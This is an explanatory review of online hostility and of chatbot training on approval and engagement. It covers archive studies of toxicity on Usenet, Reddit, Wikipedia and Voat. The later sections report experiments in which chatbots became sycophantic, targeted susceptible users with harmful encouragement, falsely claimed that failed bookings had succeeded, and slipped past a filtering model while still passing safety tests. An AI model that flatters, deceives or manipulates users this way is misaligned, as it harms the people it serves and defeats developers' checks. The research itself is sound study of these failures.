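Generative AI has made it much cheaper to produce posts in bulk. In 2024, researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One image, with 40 million views, was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Some pages sent viewers to ad-filled websites or sold them products. Many commenters did not seem to realize that the images were artificial.

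Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, looked for similar material on YouTube in 2025. Among 15,000 of the most popular channels, it found 278 that posted only low-quality AI videos, which together had 63 billion views. When it opened a new account, 104 of the first 500 videos YouTube showed were of this kind. Little of this material is hostile, but it can still win attention by deceiving people, as with an invented photograph of a child with a birthday cake. It is therefore more relevant to manipulation than to toxicity.

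Platforms have responded by removing accounts and withholding payments. Meta said in July 2025 that in the first half of the year it had acted against about 500,000 Facebook accounts for spam or fake engagement and removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators. It also said it would temporarily stop paying accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work and would reduce their reach. That month, YouTube clarified its rule against paying for mass-produced videos.

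Removal figures do not show how much such material remains, and operators can replace a banned account cheaply. Withholding payments should deter people who depend on the platform for income. It will do less to deter those who earn money on other sites or want to influence an election, because they benefit from the extra views whether or not the platform pays.

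## Have online communities declined from collaborative beginnings?

According to a popular story, early online communities were small and cooperative, and turned hostile as the internet grew and companies began to compete for attention. If engagement ranking is the main cause of hostility, communities should have been clearly more civil before platforms adopted it, and those that never adopted it should have stayed civil. Researchers can check both predictions against archives of old comments, though these record only what people wrote.

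### Eternal September

Complaints about decline are older than engagement ranking. Usenet, a decentralized system of discussion groups created in 1979, mostly served computer professionals, hobbyists and students. Every September, new students at North American universities gained access, and regular users complained that the newcomers ignored Usenet's etiquette. The newcomers eventually learned the customs or quit.

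In late 1993, commercial internet providers began offering Usenet to home users, and inexperienced users started arriving all year round. In January 1994, one regular joked that September 1993 would be remembered as the September that never ended. America Online, one of the largest providers, joined in March 1994. The period became known as "Eternal September", and GitHub, a site where programmers build software together, reused the name in February 2026 when discussing the strain that AI-assisted programming puts on people who maintain open-source software.

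No company ranked Usenet posts by predicted engagement. Newcomers learned the norms from experienced users, and this stopped working when too many arrived at once. But the regulars' complaints do not show that Usenet became more hostile, because a beginner who asks a question the group has often answered can be annoying without being toxic.

### Thirty-four years of comments

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared Usenet with seven later platforms, using about 500 million comments. The study counted a comment as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored it above 0.6. The ranges in the table cover different topics, such as news, politics and vaccines.

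| Platform | Years covered | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Usenet was about as toxic as the mainstream platforms that followed it. Voat and Gab, which did little moderation, were the most toxic. Toxicity also varied greatly by topic. On Reddit, 1% of comments in the science forum were toxic, compared with 9% in the news forum, a wider gap than between Usenet and Facebook.

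Across the decades, longer conversations were also more toxic in almost every collection, and toxic conversations lost participants at about the same rate as others. Avalle and colleagues conclude that human behaviour plays a pivotal role in online hostility, whatever the platform. They also found that among comments above the toxicity threshold, the more toxic ones did not attract more likes. This counts against the idea that people reward rudeness with likes, though the earlier studies of outrage and likes measured moral anger, which can be polite.

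However, the comparison has no separate figure for Usenet before the Eternal September. Three of the four Usenet collections begin between June 1992 and September 1994, and all four run to the end of 2005. Each percentage is an average over the whole period, so it mostly describes Usenet after that change began. Usenet also supplied only about 1% of the comments in the study, while a single collection of Facebook news comments supplied three quarters.

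Moderation could hide an increase in hostility. Facebook and YouTube remove abusive comments, while Usenet was hard to moderate. If people now write more abuse and moderators delete the excess before researchers collect the data, the archives will show similar levels for both periods.

### Users who mellowed and users who soured

*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) examines how individual users change. Its dataset of nearly 500 million comments includes the full histories up to 2022 of about a million randomly chosen Reddit accounts, as well as discussions among 2.9 million accounts on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles.

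They grouped users by the year they began commenting and by how many comments they eventually made. For each group, they fitted a curve to the average toxicity of users' first comments, second comments and so on:

toxicity = m × log(n) + b

Here n is the position of a comment in the user's history, b is the starting level, and m is the direction of change. If m is negative, users become less toxic as they gain experience. On Reddit, m was negative for people who joined in the early years, reached zero for those who joined around 2013, and was positive for those who joined later, who tended to become more toxic the longer they stayed.

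Blumer and Kleinberg checked this against the share of Reddit comments with more downvotes than upvotes. The trend in this measure also reversed, but around 2015. On Wikipedia, the trend in toxicity reversed in 2013 as well, though the change was visible only among the accounts with the fewest edits.

Heavy users differed from light users from the start. On Reddit, people who went on to comment a lot were more toxic than others in their first comment, whereas on Wikipedia, the most active users were the least toxic. Wikipedia enforces its norms strongly, which may drive hostile people away or discourage them from joining.

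### How both studies can be right

Avalle and colleagues measured how much of the conversation was toxic, while Blumer and Kleinberg measured how users changed. The overall share of toxic comments can stay the same even if users go from becoming less toxic with experience to becoming more toxic. Suppose that in an early period, 8% of users' comments are toxic when they join and 6% are toxic once they have experience, and that in a later period these figures are reversed. If new and experienced users write equal numbers of comments, the overall share is 7% in both periods.

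*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than a billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014 and found that the average comment got shorter. Yet within each year's group of new users, comments got longer after an initial drop. Later groups wrote shorter comments and kept arriving in large numbers, which lowered the overall average. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

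Avalle and colleagues' results seem to conflict more directly with Blumer and Kleinberg's. Avalle and colleagues found little link between users' toxicity and how long they were active on a platform. But they compared long-term users with users who left early, while Blumer and Kleinberg followed the same users from one comment to the next. Long-term users can become more toxic over the years and still have the same average toxicity as users who left early.

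It is also uncertain whether time on Reddit changed anyone. A user's experience and the calendar advance together, so the trend in a user's comments combines the two:

observed change per year = effect of experience + effect of the times

If all of Reddit had become calmer until 2013 and angrier afterwards, users would show the same reversal even if experience had no effect on them. Researchers could separate site-wide change from the effect of experience only by assuming something about one of them, such as that new users' starting level of anger reflects only site-wide change. The reversal is therefore good evidence that something changed in the mid-2010s, but weaker evidence that using platforms had begun to make people more hostile.

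### Scoring old comments with a modern classifier

Both studies depend on a classifier trained mostly on recent text. It may miss insults that have gone out of fashion, and it applies current standards to remarks that readers in 1995 might have found acceptable. The first error understates toxicity in older conversations and the second overstates it, and nobody knows which is larger.

To test whether toxic Usenet comments missed by Perspective would change their results, Avalle and colleagues relabelled a random share of the non-toxic comments as toxic and checked whether the relationship between conversation length and toxicity stayed the same. In three of the four collections, small error rates made no significant difference. But this test does not support the comparison between Usenet and later platforms, which depends on the overall share of toxic comments. If Perspective scored 7% of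 comments as toxic and wrongly scored 3% of the rest as non-toxic, the true share would be almost 10%, higher than on Facebook, YouTube or Twitter.

The same problem could affect trends within a user's history. If Perspective recognizes recent insults better than old ones, users will seem to become more toxic over time even if they do not change. A steady bias of this kind could shift the date of the reversal, but it would not explain why early users seemed to become less toxic. The downvotes help here too because they record how readers reacted at the time, though people also downvote comments they merely disagree with.

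Blumer and Kleinberg's scores for the two sites also come from different versions of Perspective. The Wikipedia scores date from 2018 or earlier and the Reddit scores from 2023 and 2024. Comparing the direction of change on the two sites is safer than comparing their levels of toxicity.

### A reversal without an engagement-ranked feed

Wikipedia's talk pages do not rank comments by predicted engagement. Editors go to an article's talk page and read what others have written there. If users' behaviour worsened there too, engagement ranking cannot be the only cause.

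Reddit is a less clear case. Its users' votes, a form of engagement, affect the order of posts and comments, but readers can also vote a hostile comment down, which they cannot do by replying to it. The timing does not fit some of the best-known ranking changes either, since Twitter's ranked timeline (2016) and Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change (2018) both came several years after the reversal on Reddit and Wikipedia.

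Ranking could still have affected Wikipedia indirectly, because many of its editors also use social media and may bring habits from there. The Wikipedia evidence is also limited, because the reversal appeared only among the least active accounts. Someone who posts a few angry comments and leaves has had little time to learn from Wikipedia, so a change in who came to the site could explain the result.

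### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

A community can become less welcoming without becoming more abusive. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined for years. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, tested whether the quality of new editors had fallen. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they rated the first edits of 100 random newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates.

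The share of newcomers who were at least trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed about the same. But the community began to treat these well-meaning newcomers differently:

| Well-meaning newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reversed in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

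Halfaker and colleagues blame part of the decline on how Wikipedia handled its rapid growth. Volunteers built software to fight vandalism, and by 2010 such tools made about 40% of the reversals of well-meaning newcomers' edits, up from none in 2006. The tools also made it easier to ignore newcomers who tried to discuss a reversal. Editors who had reversed an edit by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Editors who used Huggle, a program for reviewing edits as fast as possible, replied only 7% of the time on average.

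The rules also became harder to change. Wikipedia accepted 12% of proposed policies in 2005 and about 7% in later years, and it increasingly rejected newer editors' changes to existing policies.

Reversals in the first session probably explain only a small part of the decline, though. They affected an extra 12% of well-meaning newcomers. If about a quarter of those people would otherwise have stayed, and all of them quit, the share who stayed would have fallen by about 3 percentage points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles, later rejections and a colder atmosphere may account for some of the rest. Halfaker and colleagues also found that rejection did not fully explain why newcomers became less likely to stay over the years.

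*Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (Community Data Science Collective, 2018) found the same cycle in 769 large wikis on the hosting site Wikia. On average, they grew, levelled off and declined, while newcomers had more of their edits reversed and stayed for less time. These wikis had too few bots and editing tools for the researchers to test their effects, so the pattern does not seem to require heavy automation. According to the University of Washington (2025), successful sites of this kind typically grow steeply for five to seven years before contributions gradually decline.

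The wikis declined at a similar age but on different dates, which suggests that something about growing communities caused the decline, rather than an outside event such as the arrival of Facebook or smartphones. By contrast, the trend in toxicity reversed on Wikipedia and Reddit at around the same time, in about 2013, when Wikipedia was about 12 years old and Reddit about 8. This suggests an outside cause, although two sites are too few to establish one. The loss of contributors and the rise in hostility may therefore have different causes.

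### Forums that survived a surge

Reddit accidentally created a good test of the Eternal September theory. It used to subscribe every new user to a default list of forums. When administrators added a forum to the list, its membership jumped for a reason that had little to do with what the forum was doing at the time.

NoSleep, a forum for horror stories, had about 240,000 subscribers when it joined the list in May 2014 and more than 2 million a year later, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Surviving an “Eternal September”*. Its norms were easy to break by accident. Everyone had to comment as if the stories were true, so even "nice story" was against the rules.

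Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 people involved with NoSleep, who said the community had absorbed a surge of newcomers without major trouble. They credited a well-organized team of moderators and ordinary members who voted down comments that broke the rules. Software also helped by flagging violations automatically, reminding people of the rules as they wrote and limiting them to one story a day.

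Despite this success, one writer told the researchers that he contributed less because the moderators had tightened the rules to cope with newcomers. The interviews may also make NoSleep's experience sound better than it was, because only one of the 12 people interviewed described himself as a former member, and those who disliked the change most had probably left.

In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) analysed 45.7 million comments from ten Reddit forums, including NoSleep, that joined the site's default list in 2013 or 2014. Average comment scores (upvotes minus downvotes) dipped by about 0.35 points in the months around the change, then rose to 0.30 points above their earlier level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly less common, and the forums' language did not become more like that of the rest of Reddit. Scores were higher in months when moderators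 removed an unusually large share of comments.

These results are encouraging, but the measures are indirect. A forum with more readers has more people to upvote each comment, so scores can rise even if comments do not improve. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied newcomers may have outvoted unhappy regulars. Scores also rose in a similar forum that never joined the default list, so the increase may have had little to do with the surge of newcomers. The study did not measure toxicity, and Reddit's administrators may have picked forums that were already healthy.

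A simple model that Lin and colleagues use to explain how these forums grew can also show why the trouble might be temporary:

users next month = (1 − p) × users this month + c

Suppose a forum has 1,000 users, and each month 10% of them leave and 100 people join, so a tenth of its users are always new. If 1,000 people a month start joining instead, newcomers make up 53% of users after one month. But many of them stay and become regulars, and after a year only about 13% of users are new. The forum is much larger, but it again has plenty of experienced members to teach the norms.

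This only works if the number of people joining stops growing. If it keeps rising by 10% a month, newcomers settle at about 18% of users, nearly twice the original share. Each year's influx of students to Usenet was a single surge that the groups could absorb, but after 1993 the number of people coming online kept growing.

Sharp increases in users may disrupt small communities more than large ones, according to earlier work by Chan and colleagues cited in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of another Reddit forum that grew suddenly.

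### When hostile users arrive together

Most newcomers to NoSleep did not know its rules. Voat, a near copy of Reddit with very little moderation, instead attracted many people whom Reddit had thrown out for breaking its rules. In June 2015, Reddit banned a forum that mocked fat people, and the influx that followed crashed Voat's servers. Later bans of conspiracy forums and a large pro-Trump forum sent more people to Voat.

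Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six Voat forums on ordinary subjects such as games, pictures and jokes. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018. Toxicity stayed stable on the matching Reddit forums, so a general change in how people talk online cannot easily explain the increase.

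The newcomers mostly talked to one another and made up 60–80% of Voat's active users in most periods, so they did not need to win over its most prominent users. In a typical month, only about 3% of newcomers became as well connected as the top tenth of existing users. After 2018, newcomers and existing users mixed more, but by then many of the existing users had arrived after earlier bans. Toxicity stopped rising and stayed high until Voat closed in 2020.

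Tomašević and colleagues call their findings descriptive, because they could not follow individuals from Reddit to Voat. Some people who arrived after a ban had probably found Voat on their own. Toxicity also rose gradually instead of jumping after each ban. Even without the bans, Voat's lack of moderation might have made it more hostile over time by attracting people who wanted to be abusive.

The increase was not universal either. Voat's technology forum was barely more toxic than Reddit's, with averages of 0.136 and 0.133, while its humour forum's average was 80% higher than Reddit's. The two Voat forums shared software and site-wide rules, so the subject or the people it attracted must have made a difference.

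### Rival explanations

Growth alone is a poor explanation for the reversal on Reddit. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) reports that Reddit grew between 2011 and 2020 mainly by adding forums, while the average number of active users per forum stayed between about 3,100 and 4,100. Some forums grew enormously, but the typical user did not have to join an ever larger crowd. The default forums also show that a community can grow tenfold without obvious damage.

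Moderation has better support. Most of the least moderated platforms in Avalle and colleagues' study were the most toxic, and NoSleep's members credited strict enforcement for the community's survival. But moderation can drive away people a community needs, as Wikipedia's experience suggests. Kiene and colleagues point out that strict rules may prevent disaster during a surge of newcomers, then do harm when newcomers become scarce. It is also hard to tell how much moderation changes people's behaviour and how much it only removes evidence of bad behaviour.

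Politics probably contributed to hostility, but the 2016 US election came too late to have started the reversal in toxicity three years earlier. Blumer and Kleinberg cite work by Isaac Waller and Ashton Anderson, who found that Reddit became sharply more polarized in 2016, mostly because of new users. The election could still have made the later increase in toxicity steeper, since offline events also drove the main shifts in hostility on Twitter in 2020.

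The spread of smartphones fits the date better. Blumer and Kleinberg mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who blames smartphones for a rise in mental illness among teenagers from around 2013. But the shared date is weak evidence, because many other things changed in those years. Neither archive study compared comments written on phones with comments written on computers.

The people online have changed too. Barbosa and colleagues found that users who joined Reddit earlier wrote more and longer comments than those who joined later, perhaps because enthusiasts tend to join first. Blumer and Kleinberg followed individual Reddit users over time and found that they became more toxic, which a change in who joined cannot by itself explain. But that change could have affected them indirectly, if they met more hostile people and became hostile in response. Users might also have moved from hobby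 forums to political ones as they gained experience.

GitHub shows that a site can grow without becoming more hostile. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 1.7 million GitHub conversations, which found that toxicity declined between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, users' behavior on Reddit and Wikipedia worsened. The newer study found that only about 1% of GitHub conversations were toxic in late 2024, though the share had risen slightly over the year. People on GitHub usually need one another's help to finish software, so they have a reason to stay polite that strangers arguing about the news lack.

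## Experiments that train chatbots on approval or engagement

Companies can train chatbots on the same signals that platforms use to rank posts, such as ratings, longer sessions and return visits. Researchers have tested whether this training makes chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against the users' interests. They have also tested whether it can teach chatbots to deceive.

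### How a rating becomes a reward

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the three main stages in which developers usually build a chatbot. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example prompts paired with good responses. The last stage, preference training, uses people's judgments. In its classic form, raters compare responses to the same prompt and pick the best, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The chatbot then learns by trial and error to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

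The reward model's score reflects what raters approve of, whatever their reasons. A rater who cannot check an answer may prefer a confident, agreeable one to a correct but unwelcome one. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree with users. Engagement-based ranking has the same weakness when it counts an angry reply as a success.

Companies can train chatbots on ratings from users instead of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a thumbs-up costs the company nothing and that satisfied users tend to use a product more. A company can also skip ratings and reward replies that make people send another message or come back next month. But users often judge advice about their own lives, so they have more reason than paid raters to reward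 what they want to hear. A chatbot also has more information about its user than about an anonymous rater, and can tailor its replies to that user.

A chatbot writes new text for one person, using whatever that person has just disclosed, while a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. Training also changes the writer directly, so a company can change every conversation at once by releasing a new version of its chatbot. A platform's culture changes only if thousands of posters notice what earns attention and adapt. Training a chatbot on approval is also likely to favour flattery over abuse, because a user whom it insults will probably leave, and a private chat has none of the onlookers and opponents that hostile posts draw in on a platform.

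### Do human ratings teach flattery?

An early test from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined five chatbots from three companies (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

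"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human ratings encourage chatbots to agree with users, using 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these features to predict which response the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

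Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each false answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows that a reward model can score flattery selected this way above the truth, but it doesn't measure how often that happens with ordinary flattery.

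Training against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' errors. But it was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training had probably contributed.

Later studies also cast doubt on the idea that ratings are the main cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with sound claims from agreement that the facts did not justify. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference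 for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

The exceptions depended on who was rating. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company that trains a chatbot on its own users' votes may therefore get a more flattering chatbot than a company that recruits a varied panel of raters.

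Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models whose developers had released every intermediate version. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It made one model, Tülu 3, more likely to echo users' opinions (from 85% to 92%) but less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure (from 51% to 45%).

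The small models may still have picked up flattery that human ratings created, because much of their fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. Even so, sycophancy evidently does not depend on one training stage alone.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research tested engagement as a reward on real users. Its app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on records of past chats to predict how users would respond to a reply. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score, which is a form of engagement-based ranking.

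The company compared three versions of the reward model over 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%.

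Choosing replies that prolonged the chat produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in return visits. Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it brought back twice as many additional users. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that session length is a poor guide to what people value, although returning to an app does not prove that it benefits the user.

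Star ratings were much less useful to the company. Users gave the top mark to 84% of the replies they rated, and reward models trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. A business that wants more activity therefore has a reason to train on users' behavior instead of their ratings.

The study did not measure harms or identify what the winning replies had in common. They could have been more flattering, more suspenseful or better written. The paper also reads like a draft, with the letter X in place of some results. But it is rare evidence from real users that a company can increase retention by selecting a chatbot's replies for that purpose.

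### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues used approval to retrain a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, then ran the new version with the simulated users again.

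| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
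| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues ran versions in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful desires. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else good advice.

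An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose 98% of users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of sound advice 40% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. The average approval rate is then:

- Sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.792
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
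- Encouragement for the 2% only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

Targeting the minority earns the most approval but raises average approval by only one percentage point. A company that tracked only the average would see a slight rise in approval and miss the targeting.

In the experiment, the background details described the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot. But the targeting also appeared when the researchers removed those descriptions.

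### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing general safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the chatbot in the therapy setting remained almost as harmful. It scored better on standard safety tests, however, which could give a developer false confidence. The tests were already poor at detecting the harmful behavior because they did not contain the cues that triggered it. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

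The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead questioned whether the user should travel, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter had trouble recognizing this as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that were not removed.

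When the researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer, but a developer who reads it looking for malice could easily miss the problem.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

The Williams experiments trained a chatbot to please the person it was talking to, while *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to compete for an audience's approval. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each message and explained why. The models then learned from the winning messages and the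 audience's explanations.

The win rate in the table is how often the audience preferred the trained model to its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
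| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78. Election messages also became more populist. The share that GPT-4o flagged as populist rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

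El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off sound more dramatic than the individual models' results do. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The summary also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, although Llama's disinformation on social media fell.

The harms also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation did not increase on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

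The false claims that GPT-4o caught cannot account for most of the models' success. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 points more often than an even contest would predict, while the share of pitches flagged as false rose by only 0.3 points. El and Zou also showed pairs of these pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that deception was the reason. A seller could perhaps remove the false pitches and keep most of the benefit.

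Competition makes the incentive worse. Training a model this way gives an advantage only over a rival that has not done the same. If both do it, each should again win about half the time, but their models still make the extra false claims. Immorlica and colleagues model a similar situation, in which rival creators keep adding clickbait to keep up with each other.

### What simulated users cannot show

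In all of the Williams experiments, the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The results show that training can find and exploit a weakness if users have it, but not how many real people would approve of a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues call the harmful-advice setting unrealistic and say that testing their chatbots on real users would be costly and perhaps unethical.

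Real people can also discover false claims outside the chat. A traveller eventually finds out that no flight was booked, and a customer can see that a watch case is not silicone. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented facts in ways a simulated audience doesn't. However, an experiment with one or two exchanges per conversation cannot capture the trust that builds up over months. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable.

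The results may also not carry over to leading commercial models, which are far more capable than the ones tested. Williams and colleagues did find similar harms in a model with 27 billion parameters, about three times as large as their main one. But a more capable model might follow its safety rules more reliably, or it might find subtler ways to win approval. Companies also combine user feedback with other rewards, filters and tests, and outsiders rarely know how much weight each one gets. Still, the risk isn't purely hypothetical, since OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 for being too sycophantic.

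### How a user's feelings change the answer

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven finished commercial models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each model first judged the person who wrote the post as a third party, then answered the same post as if that person were the user. In one post, a juror had recognized the defendant as a jerk from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when judging the juror as a third party, but only gently questioned it when addressing the juror directly. It dropped the criticism when the researchers added that the user had been feeling sad lately.

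When replying to users, the models left out between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama) of the critical judgments they made when researchers asked for an evaluation. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, since the researchers gave no instruction for the replies. The effect of emotion is cleaner evidence because only the user's mood changed. Saying that the user was lonely raised the share of missing criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy.

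A second set of posts expressed unpopular opinions. When the users were sad or angry, the models mostly commented on a broader theme and took no position, rather than agreeing. A test that looks only for false agreement would miss this evasion.

Training chatbots to sound friendly may add to the problem. A 2026 *Nature* study by Lujain Ibrahim and others, cited by Li and colleagues, found that models agreed more with users' false beliefs when the users expressed sadness, and that training the models to be warm strengthened this effect.

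Personal information about the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question. Unjustified agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to the match between the profile and the question. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore flatter them more, though what chatbots actually remember is patchier than these profiles.

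### Training chatbots to flatter less

Changing the reward can reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange in which a user asked for truthful answers before each conversation their reward model scored. When they used the scores to pick the best of many responses, the chosen ones were less sycophantic than those picked with the ordinary reward model. But a better reward model can only select from the responses a chatbot produces. The researchers also tested an ideal reward model that always favored truthful responses, using it to pick from 4,096 responses by a model instructed to flatter. For the hardest misconceptions, about a quarter of the selected responses were still sycophantic.

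Many developers now use a language model to judge responses against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for 20 attractive values that they suspected would encourage flattery. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of criteria, and again with criteria that favoured the opposite value.

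| Criteria used in training | Unjustified agreement |
|---|---|
| Favour the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Favour the opposite | 36.9% |

Criteria that favoured the opposite value lowered unjustified agreement by only one point compared with neutral criteria. The exception was empathy, where criteria that discouraged it did not bring flattery below the neutral level. Developers may therefore gain more by removing instructions to agree than by making a chatbot colder. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training a chatbot's tone separately from its judgment so that it can be kind and still disagree.

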